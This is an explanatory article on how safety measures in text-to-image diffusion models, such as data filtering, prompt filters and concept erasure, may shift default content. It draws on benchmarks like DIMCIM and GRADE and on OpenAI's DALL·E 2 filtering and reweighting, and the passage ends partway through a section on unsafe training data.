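# How safety tuning in image models pulls outputs toward prototypical default content

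## What are an image model's defaults, and what counts as safety tuning?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are well-known examples. No prompt describes a whole picture, so the model has to fill in the rest. "A table in a living room", for example, doesn't specify the table's material or shape, the colour of the walls, or whether it is day or night. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) gave four models everyday prompts of this kind and found that wooden tables dominated in all four, while glass tables were rare. The models could draw a glass table when the prompt asked for one, so wood was their default, not the only material they could draw.

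Developers also alter these models to prevent them from producing pornography, gore and other unsafe images. Many of these changes affect parts of the system that every image passes through, including images of tables. This raises the questions of whether they make wooden tables even more common when the prompt doesn't specify a material, and whether they make the model more likely to produce a wooden table when asked for a glass one.

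### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the models at issue are diffusion models. During training, a neural network learns to predict the random noise that has been mixed, in varying amounts, into captioned pictures. To make a new picture, a text encoder first turns the prompt into a text embedding, a list of numbers that will steer the image. The model then starts from a grid of pure random noise and removes the noise in steps. At each step, the network takes in the noisy image, the text embedding and the step number, and predicts the noise. The sampler, the procedure that runs the steps, then removes some of it. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026), for example, studies a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that uses 28 steps. Many models work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels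 at the end.

The same prompt gives a different picture each time because each run starts from different noise. One run could produce an oak table and the next a steel one. If the model has a strong default, nearly every run produces a table of the same material.

Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the denoising network's internal activity at steps 6, 13 and 21. Its answers about things the prompt had specified were about equally good at all three steps. Its answers about things the prompt had left open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was just "capital letter a", tended to improve as the image formed. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, whereas textures, clothing and colours became much more readable later. This is consistent with the image model settling the arrangement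 of a scene before its surfaces, although a colour may already be settled before the language model can read it.

Another control, the guidance scale γ, sets how strongly the sampler pushes the image toward the prompt. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) trained a network with the label randomly removed some of the time, so that it learned to predict noise with and without a description. At each step, the sampler can then compare the prediction for the real prompt with the prediction for an empty "null" prompt and exaggerate the difference. There is no exaggeration at γ = 1, and Teotia and colleagues ran their main tests at γ = 7.5. Ho and Salimans presented the method as improving individual images but reducing the diversity among them.

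### Defaults, prototypes and typical examples

Default content is whatever a model draws when the prompt does not specify a detail. It can be identified only across many images. Ninety-five wooden tables in a hundred images are evidence of a default, but a single wooden table is not, since every table has to be made of something. A model's default variety is the spread of such unrequested attributes across many images from one prompt. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "default behavior" in much the same sense, and its stock example is that 98% of generated cookies are round.

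Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, use the term "attribute hallucination" when a model adds a property that the prompt neither states nor implies, such as making "a doctor" a man in a white coat or "a wedding cake" tall, tiered and white. The term is misleading because any picture of a cake must give it some height and colour. Their examples are troubling because models make the same choices repeatedly, which the definition leaves out. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses "default images" in a different sense, mainly for the stock motifs that models fall back on when a prompt contains something outside their training data. That sense doesn't fit the defaults for a word like "table", which is common in training data.

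A prototype is the most representative example of a category, and it can be a real member or an average of many. Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge something to be. Most Americans, for instance, judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin. The most frequent image of a category, the average image and the most typical image can be different.

Frequency is a count, so if most tables in a collection of photographs are wooden, wood is the most frequent material. An average is a blend and may resemble nothing in the collection. Averaging photographs of round and square tables pixel by pixel produces a smudge, while averaging the tables' measurements produces a squarish table with rounded corners. Typicality depends on people's judgments, which don't always favor the middle of the range. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) found that tree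 experts rated species of extreme height, not average height, as the best examples of the category "tree". For categories that people build around a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet, the best example can be even rarer, since the ideal diet food has no calories.

Familiarity is not a reliable measure of typicality either. Participants in *Category Exemplar Production Norms for Hong Kong Cantonese* named the solar eclipse more often than any other astronomical phenomenon, though they rated it less familiar than the average item in its category. They were very familiar with dogs but hardly ever named them as farm animals.

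An image model's default is the most common kind of image among its samples, not the single most probable image. Wooden tables can make up most of a model's output because there are so many different pictures of wooden tables, even if no one picture is especially probable. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that searches for the images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest probability density. It returned cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, even though the training data contained no cartoons and ordinary sampling never produces such images in practice.

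The wooden table is probably both the most common kind of table and a highly typical one, so researchers can't tell from its popularity in generated images whether models drift toward what is common or toward what people find representative. To find out, they need to test categories in which the most common examples aren't the most representative ones.

### Where safety measures act

"Safety tuning" is used loosely here for any change that is meant to prevent unsafe images and that can alter what the model draws. Surveys of the field divide the methods in slightly different ways. Following an image from training to finished picture gives five places where a measure can act:

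- In the training data, developers remove unsafe pictures before the model learns from them; *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) cites Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a case of retraining on filtered data.
- At the prompt, a filter can discard any request whose embedding lies too close to that of a listed unsafe one, a scheme that *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) sets out, or another program can clean up the request first, as in *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025).
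- At the text encoder, a method can change the encoder or its output, the text embedding, so that an unsafe meaning does not reach the denoising network; *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) adjusts the embedding while the image is forming.
- In the denoising network, further training changes the weights, either to avoid unsafe images in general (safety fine-tuning) or to stop the model from drawing one named concept (concept erasure).
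- During sampling, a method can steer the denoising steps away from unsafe content and leave the weights alone; *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) does so by regulating attention, the mechanism through which parts of the image and the prompt influence one another.

Many systems also run a safety checker on the finished image. It can withhold the image but does not redraw it, so it has little effect on defaults.

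Safety measures differ in how much harmless content they can change, depending on where they act. A prompt filter does not alter the images produced from prompts it accepts, whereas new training data or weights apply to every prompt. *When Safety Collides* (2026) notes that editing a model may degrade its images in safe as well as unsafe domains. After concept erasure, the model still has to draw something when a prompt names the erased concept. Some methods choose the replacement explicitly, and it may itself be a bland default.

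Guidance and preference tuning commonly run alongside safety measures and can make images uniform in the same way, but neither is a safety measure. Preference tuning trains a model to produce images that people, or a model of their taste, score highly. Teotia and colleagues attribute the limited diversity of leading models to optimisation for human preference. Training on a critic's judgments can also leave a model with visual habits that no user requested. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) tests for such habits by having a vision-language model answer four yes/no questions about unrequested styles for every test image; one of the critics in its experiments favours sunsets. So if a released model draws duller tables than its predecessor, safety training is only one possible cause. Isolating the effect of a safety measure requires a comparison with the base model, which is the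 same model before the measure was applied, at the same guidance scale and with the same preference tuning.

### Three effects that are easy to confuse

In a hypothetical comparison, a base model generates 100 pictures from the prompt "three green apples on a glass table", and the same model generates 100 more after a safety measure is applied. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose all two hundred pictures show three green apples on a glass table, as the prompt requested. The base model's pictures are set in kitchens, gardens and photographic studios, and the tables are round, square and oblong. In the later set, the same round table stands by the same window every time. The later model's pictures vary less in the details the prompt left open, but they would still get a perfect score on a test that checks only what was requested.

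Suppose that thirty of the later pictures get the request wrong. Some have two apples or five, some have a marble table, and in a few the tablecloth is green instead. Prompt compliance, the share of requested objects and attributes that appear correctly, has fallen. Requested content has been lost, but it need not be replaced by anything in particular. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) describes two common colour errors, neither of which is a return to a default: swapping, in which two objects exchange colours, and leakage, in which the colour appears on the background instead.

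But suppose that in those thirty failures the table is nearly always wooden and the apples are nearly always red, as they are when the model gets the plain prompt "apples on a table". Then the model has replaced the lost details with its defaults. This comes closest to what people mean when they say that safety training pulls images toward a prototype.

Replacement is also the easiest of the three to overstate. Suppose the base model makes 90% of tables wooden when the prompt names no material. A damaged model that no longer responds to the word "glass" will then make about 90% of tables wooden even when the prompt asks for glass. These failures will look like a pull toward the default, although the model has only lost its response to one word. To show that a safety measure strengthens the default, a study has to find that more than 90% of the failures are wooden, or that the tuned model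 makes more than 90% of tables wooden when the prompt names no material.

Variety and compliance can move in opposite directions, which a single score for "quality" or "alignment" would hide. When Teotia and colleagues raised the guidance scale on one model, it drew requested attributes more reliably but varied the unrequested ones less.

### What the common measures can and cannot detect

Four measures recur in studies of safety methods. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) estimates how far a set of generated images is from a reference set of real ones. It is a rough guide to realism and doesn't take the prompt into account. The measure introduced in *CLIPScore* (2021) uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions, to give a single score for how well an image and a text match overall. *TIFA* (2023) breaks the prompt into questions, such as whether the apples are green, and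 has a second model answer them from the image. GenEval, by Ghosh and colleagues, also checks individual details, but it uses an object detector to find the objects, count them and compare their positions, and then a classifier to judge their colours.

The choice of measure matters for the apples because CLIPScore is weak on number. In a study with human judges, Ghosh and colleagues found that GenEval agreed with people on counting 22 percentage points more often than CLIPScore did. But GenEval's prompts cover only counts from two to four, eleven basic colours and four relative positions. They include no materials, so a model could replace every glass table with a wooden one without lowering its score. TIFA's questions can cover a material if the question-writing model includes it and the answering model can tell glass from clear plastic.

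The detail-by-detail tests also make mistakes. *DynEval* (2026), which proposes a rival measure, criticizes GenEval for depending on its detector and TIFA for inaccurate scoring. *EPIC* (2026) gives figures for the GenEval problem. A newer AI model rechecked 227 images from the paper's own method that GenEval had marked wrong, and judged 190 of them to be right. That audit covers one method and relies on another machine judge, but it is reason enough not to read much into a drop of a point or two. Comparing a model before and after safety training removes some of the error, since the same detector scores both sets of images, but the detector may still do worse on one set if the training has changed the images' style.

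FID is a poor guide to how often particular attributes appear. Rassin and colleagues used both FID and a direct tally of attributes, such as the shapes of cookies, to measure how far images from three versions of Stable Diffusion departed from a reference set. The correlations between the two measures were 0.12, 0 and 0. An unchanged FID in a safety paper is therefore very little evidence about defaults. The other three measures don't track defaults either, because each scores one picture at a time against its prompt. Checking whether a model now makes every table wooden requires generating many pictures from the same prompt and counting the wooden tables.

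## What do image models draw when the prompt leaves things open?

Teotia and colleagues built their benchmark, DIMCIM ("Does-it/Can-it"), to do this kind of counting for everyday objects. It also tests whether a model can draw less usual versions of them when a prompt asks. Together with several later studies, it shows how strong defaults already are before anyone applies an experimental safety method. However, the models in these studies had already been modified in other ways. For example, the developers of LDM2.1, the smallest model Teotia and colleagues tested, had fine-tuned it on pictures chosen for their looks. The base model in a safety study will also have its own defaults.

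### How DIMCIM turns pictures into scores

The benchmark starts from captions that people wrote for photographs in COCO, a public collection of images of common objects. Teotia and colleagues chose 30 objects, such as tables, birds and refrigerators, and 31 captions for each. They left out people to avoid taking a position on what a proper mix of people would be. A language model then removed any visual description of the object, so that "A wooden table in a living room" became "A table in a living room". This produced 930 plain prompts. The language model also listed 494 attributes that the objects could have and added them to the plain prompts one at a time, skipping any that sounded unnatural in the scene. The result was 14,641 prompts with an added attribute. The image models drew 30 pictures for each of these, and an equal number from the plain prompts.

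To score a picture, a vision-language model estimates the probability that the answer to a question like "Does this figure show a metal dining table?" is yes. The question leaves out the living room, because the researchers found that the background otherwise affected the result. The model answers the same question for every other material on the list. The score S of an attribute, for one prompt, is then:

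S = (average probability for this attribute) − (average probability for the other attributes of its type)

Here is an example with invented numbers. The prompt is "a table in a living room" and the possible materials are wood, metal, glass and plastic. Across the pictures, wood averages 0.85 and the other three average 0.10 each. Wood scores 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. Glass scores 0.10 − (0.85 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 = −0.25, and so do metal and plastic. To measure default variety, Teotia and colleagues ignore the minus signs, average the scores and subtract the result from 1. The average here is (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.375, so the variety score is 0.625. If all four materials had the same average, the variety score would be 1.

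The compliance score uses the same S, but calculated on pictures from prompts that name the attribute. If the pictures for "a glass table in a living room" average 0.70 for glass and 0.15 for each other material, glass scores 0.55. If the model still draws its usual wooden tables for that prompt, glass scores −0.25. The compliance score is the average across all these prompts.

Neither score is a percentage. A compliance score of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of the pictures are right, because S also falls when the scoring model is unsure about a correct picture. The variety score's lower limit is above zero and depends on how many materials are on the list. If every table is wooden and the scoring model is always certain and correct, wood scores 1 and the other three materials score −1/3 each, which gives a variety score of 0.5. With ten materials, the same result would score 0.8. Small differences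 between models may therefore matter more than they appear to. The variety score can also rise when a picture is too vague to show any material clearly, because such a picture counts as balanced under this formula.

### Better compliance, less variety

Teotia and colleagues tested two generations of a latent diffusion model, LDM2.1 and LDM3.5L, along with FLUX.1-dev and a proprietary model they call Flow-Int.

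| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Default variety | Prompt compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Variety falls with each increase in model size. Compliance mostly rises, but LDM3.5L complies better than FLUX.1-dev, which is 50% larger. The four models also differ in data and design, so the table can't show that size causes these changes.

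The guidance test is cleaner because it changes one setting on one model, Flow-Int. Raising the guidance scale from 2.0 to 5.0 increased compliance from 0.261 to 0.309 and cut variety from 0.839 to 0.809. Raising it further to 7.5, the scale used for the table above, changed little, with compliance at 0.315 and variety at 0.802. Some trade-off is expected, since guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect, but its size is surprising. Going from 2.0 to 7.5 lowered Flow-Int's variety score by 0.037, more than the 0.030 gap between LDM2.1 and FLUX.1-dev. Someone comparing two models at different guidance scales could easily mistake the effect of the setting for a difference between the models.

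Rassin and colleagues found a wider gap with a different measure. They used their method, GRADE, to test 12 models on 100 everyday concepts with about four attributes each, and each model drew 60,000 pictures. GRADE measures variety by normalised entropy, which is 0 when every picture shows the same value of an attribute and 1 when all the values are equally common. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.64 and FLUX.1-dev scored 0.47. For "a princess at a children's party", FLUX.1-dev scored 0.22, because its princesses were consistently white and wore a dress and a tiara.

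Rassin and colleagues count an attribute as having a default when one value appears in at least 80% of the pictures. Depending on the model, 39% to 56% of the attributes they tested had a default, even when they pooled pictures from six different prompts. Larger models again produced less varied pictures (the correlation between size and variety was −0.7), while models that more often failed to draw the requested object produced more varied ones. The researchers warn against drawing causal conclusions from 12 models with different data and architectures. Still, both studies found the same pattern, so a safety method that makes a model worse at following prompts won't necessarily make its pictures more alike.

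### Requests that models fail to carry out

Most of the models in DIMCIM had little trouble with colours, materials, patterns and dog breeds. The failures that Teotia and colleagues found were mostly of other sorts:

- All the models did badly with negation. They drew blankets on beds "without blanket", and most drew wheels on suitcases "without wheels".
- Most models struggled to tell "open" from "closed" on request, although plain prompts produced both. LDM3.5L drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but had difficulty when it asked for closed ones.
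- None of the models could draw an inverted bowl.
- FLUX.1-dev, the largest model, was worse than smaller ones at broken umbrellas, curly-haired dogs, foals and boats on land.

These failures relate to defaults in different ways. Drawing an intact umbrella instead of a broken one looks like a return to the usual case. The blanket on the bed is harder to interpret, because the prompt contains the word "blanket" and the model may be drawing what the word names. LDM3.5L's failure to draw closed wings on request is odder still. It draws them when the prompt doesn't ask for them, so neither a lack of ability nor a missing default explains the failure.

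In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a default interferes with a request. They wrote 1,831 sets of three prompts about social stereotypes. In each set, one prompt leaves an attribute open, another requests the stereotype and the third requests its opposite. Qwen-Image draws a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and it still drew a man in every sampled picture when the prompt was "a woman mover helping with relocation".

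Across the benchmark, 52% of Qwen-Image's pictures from the open prompts showed the stereotype and 5% showed the opposite. Dai and colleagues began with 4,705 candidate sets and kept the ones in which Qwen-Image leaned toward the stereotype, so these figures do not measure how common stereotypes are in general. The benchmark is more useful for comparing scenes with strong and weak defaults. Where all three pictures from the open prompt showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite 54%.

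The 97% is not much of an achievement, since the model would have drawn the stereotype anyway. Requests for the opposite succeeded 54% of the time with the strongest default but only about 38% of the time with no default, perhaps partly because the scenes with no default include more attributes that are hard to show in a picture. So compliance with unusual requests didn't fall as the default got stronger, but the failures showed the stereotype more often. With no default, 2.8% of the pictures for these requests showed the stereotype instead, and most failures showed neither attribute. With the strongest default, 31% showed the stereotype, about two thirds of the failures. Default content therefore replaces requested content even without any added safety method.

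Newer models that follow prompts well have these defaults too. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its pictures, but its pictures from open prompts were the most stereotyped on average of the four models tested, scoring 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. Stable Diffusion 3 matched the prompt in 77.9% of its pictures and averaged 3.22 for stereotyping.

### Defaults follow the training pictures

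To find out where defaults come from, Teotia and colleagues trained a version of Flow-Int only on CC12M, a public collection of captioned images. They scored the training images that contained their 30 objects in the same way as the generated images. The correlation between the two sets of attribute scores was 0.85. For example, both sets of images had many ceramic bowls and few wooden ones.

Birds were an exception. Flying birds were relatively common in the training pictures, but the model rarely drew one unless the prompt asked for it. Teotia and colleagues conclude that adding more pictures of an attribute may not always be enough to change a default. They didn't test two other possible explanations. One is that the plain prompts keep the setting of the original caption, and a setting such as a branch already implies a perched bird. The other is that people may usually write "flying"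 when they caption a picture of a flying bird, so the model learns what "flying bird" means from these pictures, and they have less effect on what it draws for "bird".

Rassin and colleagues found some evidence that captions matter. They searched LAION, the collection of captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion, for captions that mention an object but leave out an attribute, such as "banana" with no colour. They then used those captions as prompts for three early versions of Stable Diffusion. The generated pictures had about as much variety as the real ones (entropy of 0.62 to 0.68, against 0.64 to 0.65) and a similar mix of attributes. For the two mixes to match, 10% to 13% of the generated pictures would have had to show a different value, such as another colour. With newly written prompts, the figure rose to 17% or 18%.

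That is good evidence that the defaults of those three models came largely from their data, but it is weaker evidence about newer models. The three were among the most varied of the twelve, with overall scores of 0.63 or 0.64. Rassin and colleagues ran no such comparison for FLUX.1-dev, which scored 0.47. Its greater uniformity could come from its training pictures, their captions or later tuning.

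*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people in an entire collection of web images. A simple linear formula, based on how often men and women each appeared with a given concept, predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. Other causes, including exaggeration by the model, may account for the rest.

### Do models exaggerate their training data?

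Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked why a model that learns to imitate its data should end up more biased than the data. They had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw people in 62 occupations, using four prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and 500 pictures for each prompt and occupation. For comparison, they took LAION pictures whose captions named the same occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures, then:

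amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Amplification is positive when the generated pictures are further from an even split than the training pictures. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures, which is 25 percentage points from an even split, and 10% in the generated ones, which is 40 points away, so the amplification was 15 points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which looks like considerable exaggeration.

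However, more than half of the captions stated the person's gender, while none of the prompts did. People tend to mention what is unusual, and 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had a caption that gave the gender, compared with 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. For engineers, the apparent exaggeration disappears when the comparison is limited to captions that, like the prompts, don't give a gender, because women made up 10% of the engineers in both those pictures and the generated ones.

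Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the occupations, matching the two kinds of text more and more closely.

| What they compared | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Prompts with random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Prompts with captions that do not state a gender | 8.66 |
| Prompts with the captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Prompts with the most similar captions that do not state a gender | 4.35 |
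| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

About two thirds of the original figure disappears by the fourth row. The last row makes the model look better because many of those captions state the gender, and the model only has to follow them. For captions that don't state it, amplification was 2.05 points. Some of the amplification left in the fourth row depends on the prompt's wording. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" someone, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference.

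A user who types "engineer" still gets 10% women from a model whose training pictures of engineers include 25%, and the matching does nothing to help that user. But it does help explain the gap. Most of the gap comes from which pictures have captions that leave gender out, and a model that copied its data perfectly would produce that part of the gap too.

A survey, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), still uses the original comparison for engineers, 10% against 25%, as its example of amplification, even though it cites the study that explained the difference away. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) is more careful. It measures how the bias of Stable Diffusion's output changes with the sampling settings, and does not try to estimate a baseline for bias in the training data, because training captions differ from users' prompts. A safety study that compares a tuned model with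 its base model avoids the caption mismatch in the same way.

### How a model settles a detail that nobody requested

The training data can explain why most tables come out wooden, but something during generation still determines whether a particular table is wood or steel. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for where this happens in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated pictures from open prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a classifier to label each image, for example as a man or a woman. Then they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the network's internal activity at each layer.

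The network has cross-attention layers, which bring information from the prompt into the image, and self-attention layers, which let parts of the image influence one another. Probes were generally more accurate just after self-attention. To check that the network's activity at these points affects the picture, Zaleska and colleagues shifted it in the direction the probes associated with men or with women, choosing between the two at random to even out the mix. On their measure of distance from the target mix, where 0 is a perfect match, the unaltered model scored 0.564. Shifting the activity after cross-attention reduced this to 0.365, and doing so after self-attention reduced it to 0.085.

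Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the choice starts in the random noise. The noise may happen to contain a hint of lipstick in one place and of a hairstyle in another, and self-attention makes the parts consistent until the whole picture shows a woman. But the noise isn't biased toward any outcome, so the trained weights or the text embedding has to be the reason one outcome is much more common than another.

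They also found that the network's activity differs depending on whether the prompt requested an attribute or the model added it unasked. A probe could tell the two cases apart 71% of the time for "woman" and 89% for "younger person", but only 57% for "sad person", where guessing would give 50%. They take this as a sign of separate mechanisms. The difference could also come from the extra word in the prompt, which changes the text embedding and therefore the network's activity, whatever the mechanism.

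Teotia and colleagues found that colours and materials were among the easiest attributes to request. This suggests that the prompt can control colours and textures even though they become readable late in generation. Yamamoto and colleagues found that attention to the prompt's words contributes less in the later steps of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### When the model does not recognise the words

Wooden tables are a default for a word that the model has learned well. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* looked at what the commercial system Midjourney draws for words it probably hasn't learned. The researchers wrote 130 short prompts, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog, and generated four pictures from each. Ten motifs kept appearing. One was a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat, which appeared for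 unrelated prompts that had nothing to do with women or birds.

The pictures resembled each other partly because they were all generated from the same random noise. With different noise, the same prompt gave pictures that shared some motifs but that a viewer might not see as related. To see whether anything similar happens in normal use, *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* analysed 757,728 pictures from public Midjourney channels, all from prompts of at most 25 characters. A program grouped pictures that looked alike and discarded the groups whose prompts were related. The remaining 4,715 groups held just under 5% of the pictures. None of the ten original motifs appeared in these groups, although there were many similar portraits and dreamlike scenes.

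The 5% isn't an estimate of how often Midjourney fails to understand its users, because the sample was limited to short prompts and the result depends on the thresholds for "alike" and "related". The figure may also include language errors, since fewer than half of the prompts were in English. If the program missed that an Italian prompt and a Romanian one both asked for a dog, it would have counted two correct pictures of dogs as a default image.

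The researchers also asked 48 people to rate from 1 to 7 how satisfied they would be with each of four pictures, given its prompt. A picture that Midjourney had made from the prompt as shown averaged 4.6, and a default image averaged 2.4. But a picture for which the researchers had secretly replaced "raven" with a nonsense word averaged 4.9, since it looked almost as if it could include a raven. Because there was only one picture for each case, the ratings are weak evidence about default images in general, but they suggest that users may not notice when a model has missed a word.

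Changing the prompt affects the two kinds of default differently. When the researchers put an unknown word into a longer prompt with familiar words, Midjourney drew the familiar things and the stock motif disappeared. A default for a familiar word is part of how the model draws that object, so adding "in a living room" to "a table" does not stop the table from being wooden. If a safety method makes a model worse at interpreting a word, the image may therefore show neither the requested object nor its usual version, and a test that checks only for wooden tables would miss the problem.

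### Defaults can change without becoming narrower

Further training can shift a model's defaults even when nobody intends it to. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared image models with faster replacements, most of them trained to produce a picture in fewer steps. For each of 14 pairs, they prompted both models for pictures of 48 objects without specifying a colour, generated 64 pictures per prompt with each model, and counted the colours. They then calculated the share of pictures that would have to change colour for the two models' mixes to match. After they subtracted the difference expected by chance, this share ranged from about 5% to 30%.

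The shifts went in different directions. Two fast versions of SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, drew fewer grey objects and more in warm colours, while the fast version of FLUX did the reverse. These opposite shifts would be hard to explain if retraining always pulled a model toward one prototype. In the five pairs the researchers checked, naming a colour in the prompt removed between 74% and 90% of the difference, so most of the change was in what the models drew by default.

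A measure of variety can miss a shift in colour. Yin and colleagues examined 1,152 combinations of a model pair, an object and a prompt. In 67 of them, the entropy of the colours hardly changed, even though at least 30% of one model's pictures would have had to change colour to match the other model's mix. Changes in CLIP score, predicted human preference and general image diversity each explained 5% or less of the variation in colour shift between objects.

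## How do data filters and prompt rewriting change the defaults?

A data filter can change a model's defaults by changing what it trains on. Image models largely copy the mix of pictures in their training data, so if a filter removes pictures of women more often than pictures of men, the model will probably draw fewer women. Prompt rewriting happens after training, and changes the user's description before it reaches the image model without changing the model itself. OpenAI has used both measures and has reported some of their side effects.

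### OpenAI's experiment with filtered data

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 OpenAI post by Alex Nichol, describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of the hundreds of millions of captioned internet pictures it had collected to train its image model DALL·E 2. For each category, OpenAI trained a classifier on a few hundred labelled examples, then improved it by having people label the pictures it was most likely to get wrong. It set the filters to catch nearly every unsafe picture, accepting many false alarms, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures didn't violate OpenAI's content policy.

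To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. As intended, the filtered model generally drew less explicit and less graphic pictures when prompts asked for them. But filtering also shifted the default for "a ceo" from more men than women to almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two reasons why its filters might remove more pictures of women than of men. Pictures on the web may show women in sexualised contexts more often, so a filter for sexual content would remove more of them even from a balanced dataset. The classifiers may also be biased and flag harmless pictures of women more readily. To check, OpenAI counted words in the captions, which the filters had not used. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

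### Did the filters remove enough women?

These counts support OpenAI's explanation, but the difference looks far too small to produce the result for "a ceo". The following arithmetic is not OpenAI's. Suppose a dataset has 100 captions with "woman" and 100 with "man". Cuts of 14% and 6% leave 86 and 94, so the share with "woman" falls from 50% to about 48%. If women start at 25% of the pictures of CEOs, the same cuts reduce their share to about 23%. To reduce it to 5%, which would fit "almost only men", a filter that removed 6% of the men would have to remove about 85% of the women.

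One possible explanation is that the filters removed a much larger share of images in some contexts than in others. The 14% is an average over every caption that contains "woman", from holiday photographs to paintings. If the classifiers often mistook stock photographs of women in business clothes for sexual content, the loss among pictures of female CEOs could have been much greater. That loss would still have to be enormous for this explanation to work, and OpenAI did not publish a separate count for pictures of CEOs.

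The word count could also have missed the most important pictures. A caption such as "our CEO at the annual meeting" doesn't give the person's gender, and neither does the prompt "a ceo". Seshadri and colleagues found that pictures with captions of this kind can have a very different mix of men and women from captioned pictures in general. If the filters removed many pictures of women with such captions, the frequency of the word "woman" would not change.

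The model may also have amplified a small change in its data, since guidance can increase the share of a group that is already in the majority. Chance may have contributed too. OpenAI described training one model of each kind and did not say how many pictures of CEOs it examined.

### Giving the remaining pictures different weights

OpenAI tried to correct the imbalance without restoring the unsafe images. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset that was evenly split between them, so cats make up two thirds of what is left. If every remaining dog counts twice during training, the model learns as though cats and dogs were still equally common.

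For real pictures, nobody has to list the groups that lost members. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of a picture x is then:

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the picture's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. For the cats and dogs, an ideal classifier based only on species would give each dog a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each cat a weight of about 0.43/0.57 = 0.75, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

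OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, a linear one on top of a small version of CLIP. A very good classifier could learn exactly which pictures the filters remove. It would then give the surviving pictures of dogs and cats the same weight and correct nothing. A weak classifier detects only that pictures of dogs in general have become rarer.

After reweighting, the reductions for the two words were 1% and −1%. OpenAI lists "man" and "woman" in the opposite order from its earlier figures, so the 1% reduction is probably for "woman" and the 1% increase for "man". Either way, a dataset that mentioned the two words equally often would stay within about half a percentage point of an even split. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, its pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's for the prompts that had shown the bias. This is some evidence that the training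 mix caused the bias, even if the word counts don't show how. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had also reported results from fine-tuning for the same time without the weights.

Reweighting can restore a group's share of the training data but not the variety within the group. If only one picture of a female CEO survives the filter, giving it a weight of 20 has the same effect as training on that picture 20 times. The model might then draw the right proportion of women but give them all the same suit and office. OpenAI's checks on reweighting did not cover variety within groups.

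Another filter in the same project removed far more data, deleting near-duplicates that made up almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI did this to stop the model from reproducing its training pictures. Some near-duplicates differed in meaningful ways, such as pictures of the same clock at different times of day, and OpenAI worried that the model would learn less about telling the time without them. People slightly preferred the pictures from the model trained without duplicates, but this overall preference doesn't show whether that model could draw a clock at four o'clock. Removing duplicates could weaken some defaults, because an image that appears thousands of times online would no longer appear thousands of times in the training data.

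### Training the same model with more or less unsafe data

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran a larger experiment of this kind. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures. Their original collection had 7.94 million pictures, and a safety classifier marked 1.2% of them as unsafe. They removed those pictures from one version of the dataset and repeated them in others. Each trained model then generated pictures from 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were attempts to get unsafe content.

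| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe pictures in the output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
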